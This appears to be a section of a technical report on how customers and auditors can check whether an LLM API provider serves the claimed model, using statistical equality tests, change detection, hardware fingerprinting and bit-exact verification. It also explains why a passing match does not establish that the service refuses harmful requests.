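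Most services offer neither seeds nor activation records. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a test that needs only ordinary answers. The tester collects answers to the same prompts from the service and from a trusted copy, then asks whether answers from different sources differ more than answers from the same source. The similarity of two answers is the number of positions at which they have the same token or character. The distance between the sources is

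average similarity within the reference + average similarity within the service − 2 × average similarity between them

Suppose the reference produces "the cat sat down" and "the cat sat still", while the service produces "the cat lay down" and "the cat lay still". The two sentences from each source agree on three words. A sentence from one source and a sentence from the other agree on 2.5 words on average, so the distance is 3 + 3 − 2 × 2.5 = 1.

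To check whether a value of 1 is unusually large, the tester shuffles the sentences between the sources and recalculates. Putting the two "down" sentences in one group and the two "still" sentences in the other also gives 1, so these four sentences don't provide evidence of a difference.

Gao and colleagues used 25 prompts, with an average of ten answers per prompt from each source. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the test detected a typical change, such as quantisation or a watermark, 77.4% of the time. It rarely distinguished FP16 from FP32, so it is poorly suited to identifying the exact format, but small rounding differences seldom cause a false alarm.

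They then tested 31 Llama services from nine providers in the summer of 2024, and flagged 11 whose answers were inconsistent with both the full-precision and the FP16 reference. Each test cost less than a dollar. Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from the reference as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different model. They could not tell from the text alone what had caused the difference.

Later tests are designed to need fewer requests and to be harder to evade. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) takes one answer per prompt from the service and typically 100 from the trusted copy. It ranks the service's answer among the others using the copy's probabilities. If the models are the same, every rank is equally likely. The paper reports that this test is more reliable than earlier ones at detecting a 4-bit model that the provider uses for only some requests.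 According to Karvonen and colleagues, it does not reliably detect 8-bit quantisation.

Testers don't have the weights of a closed model, but they can sometimes use the developer's official service as the reference. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied Gao's test in this way to three "shadow APIs", unofficial services that claim to offer well-known models. At one of them, the answers from supposed copies of GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 differed significantly from the official ones on maths and science questions. According to the paper, passing the test does not certify a service, because the test covers only the sampled prompts.

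### Watching for changes

A customer with no reference can still compare a service's current behaviour with its past behaviour. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) does this using the log-probabilities of returned tokens, and its method can detect a change as small as a single step of fine-tuning. In that study, only 23% of the services reachable through OpenRouter returned log-probabilities.

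*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) needs only the text. It looks for "border inputs", prompts for which the top two tokens are almost tied, and repeats them at a low temperature. The paper puts the cost at one thirtieth of the alternatives. If the leading token is ahead by g and the temperature is T, its probability against the other token is

1 / (1 + e^(−g/T))

When two tokens are exactly tied, each appears half the time. If a change of GPU then moves the margin between them by 0.063, the median shift that Cooper and colleagues measured in bfloat16, the leading token's share rises to only 51.6% at a temperature of 1, but to 99.8% at a temperature of 0.01.

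This sensitivity makes the method cheap to run, but it also means that a harmless change of GPU could look like a change of model. An alarm is a good reason to repeat other tests, including refusal tests. If there is no alarm, the service has probably stayed the same since the first measurement, but it may already have been running an altered model then.

### Identifying the GPU from the output

A verifier who knew the provider's hardware could match it and use a much tighter threshold. In *Hardware and Software Platform Inference*, Zhang, Foerster and colleagues (2024) tried to identify the hardware from a model's output. They asked a model to list random words, collected the log-probabilities of the top 256 candidates for each token, and trained a classifier on patterns in the bits of those numbers.

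| Test with a known model | Possible answers | Accuracy | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three GPU types, two number formats, three attention implementations | 18 | 83.9% | 5.6% |
| SGLang on two GPU types, with two formats, two kernel libraries and two ways of dividing the work | 16 | 99.1% | 6.3% |

In the first test, the classifier identified every bfloat16 set-up correctly but averaged only 68% on FP16. The coarser rounding of bfloat16 probably leaves a clearer pattern.

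These results depend on favourable conditions. Zhang and colleagues knew which model was running, could see its log-probabilities, and could train the classifier on every set-up it might encounter. The batch size also had to match, which a customer of a busy service can't arrange. In tests on image classifiers, the researchers could not distinguish two similar GPUs or two versions of CUDA. A provider could also hide its hardware by randomly changing a few bits in the log-probabilities.

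The classifier was also tested on language models it had not seen in training, but only on identifying the number format. Accuracy ranged from 22.7 to 60.3%, compared with 25% for guessing among the four formats. The method may help to check a provider's claim about its hardware, but it can't yet identify the GPU behind an unknown model from text alone.

### Removing the need for a threshold

If the provider and the verifier ran the same bit-exact kernels, such as batch-invariant ones on the same type of GPU, an honest provider's output would match the verifier's at every token, so a single mismatch would show that something differed. An FP8 cache that changes 4% of tokens would go undetected in a check of n tokens with probability 0.96ⁿ, so checking 74 tokens would detect it 95% of the time. With ordinary kernels on mixed hardware, detecting it on the same model took thousands of tokens.

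The kernels would also have to produce the same bits in prefill and decode, or the verifier would have to regenerate the answer one token at a time. The provider would need to disclose what an operator logs for an audit, including the exact weights, number formats, kernels and GPUs, plus any system prompt, the sampling method and the seed for each request.

Many providers use their own kernels and several types of GPU, so Karvonen and colleagues expect verifiers will still need statistical tests. They recommend that hosts of open-weight models at least adopt a common sampling method, which would slow inference only slightly. A developer that keeps its weights secret could run the check internally, but outsiders would have to trust its report or appoint an auditor with access to the weights.

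Cryptographic proofs could remove the need for that trust, but they are far too slow. Ong and colleagues estimate that one such method would take about 23 days to produce a proof for a 2,000-token answer from a model with 13 billion parameters.

### Why a match is not a safety result

All these tests compare a service with a reference. If the reference model answers harmful requests, an exact copy will answer them too and get a perfect score. A match is useful for safety only if somebody has already tested the reference with the same system prompt and settings.

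Even then, a provider that passes a statistical test may not refuse every request the trusted copy would refuse. In the threshold example, an honest A100 provider could pass while choosing a different token at 3% of positions, and any of those changes could matter on a borderline request. A host could also remove a safety filter that ran outside the model and blocked some of its answers, and the model's text could still match the trusted copy perfectly.

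A failed match isn't evidence of danger either, since a different template or a more cautious system prompt can cause it. An outsider has to send a service harmful requests to learn whether it refuses them. With an open-weight model, the outsider can send the same prompts to a trusted copy and compare the responses in pairs, as an operator would. The test should repeat the requests at different times of day, because the outsider can't see or control how the provider batches them.
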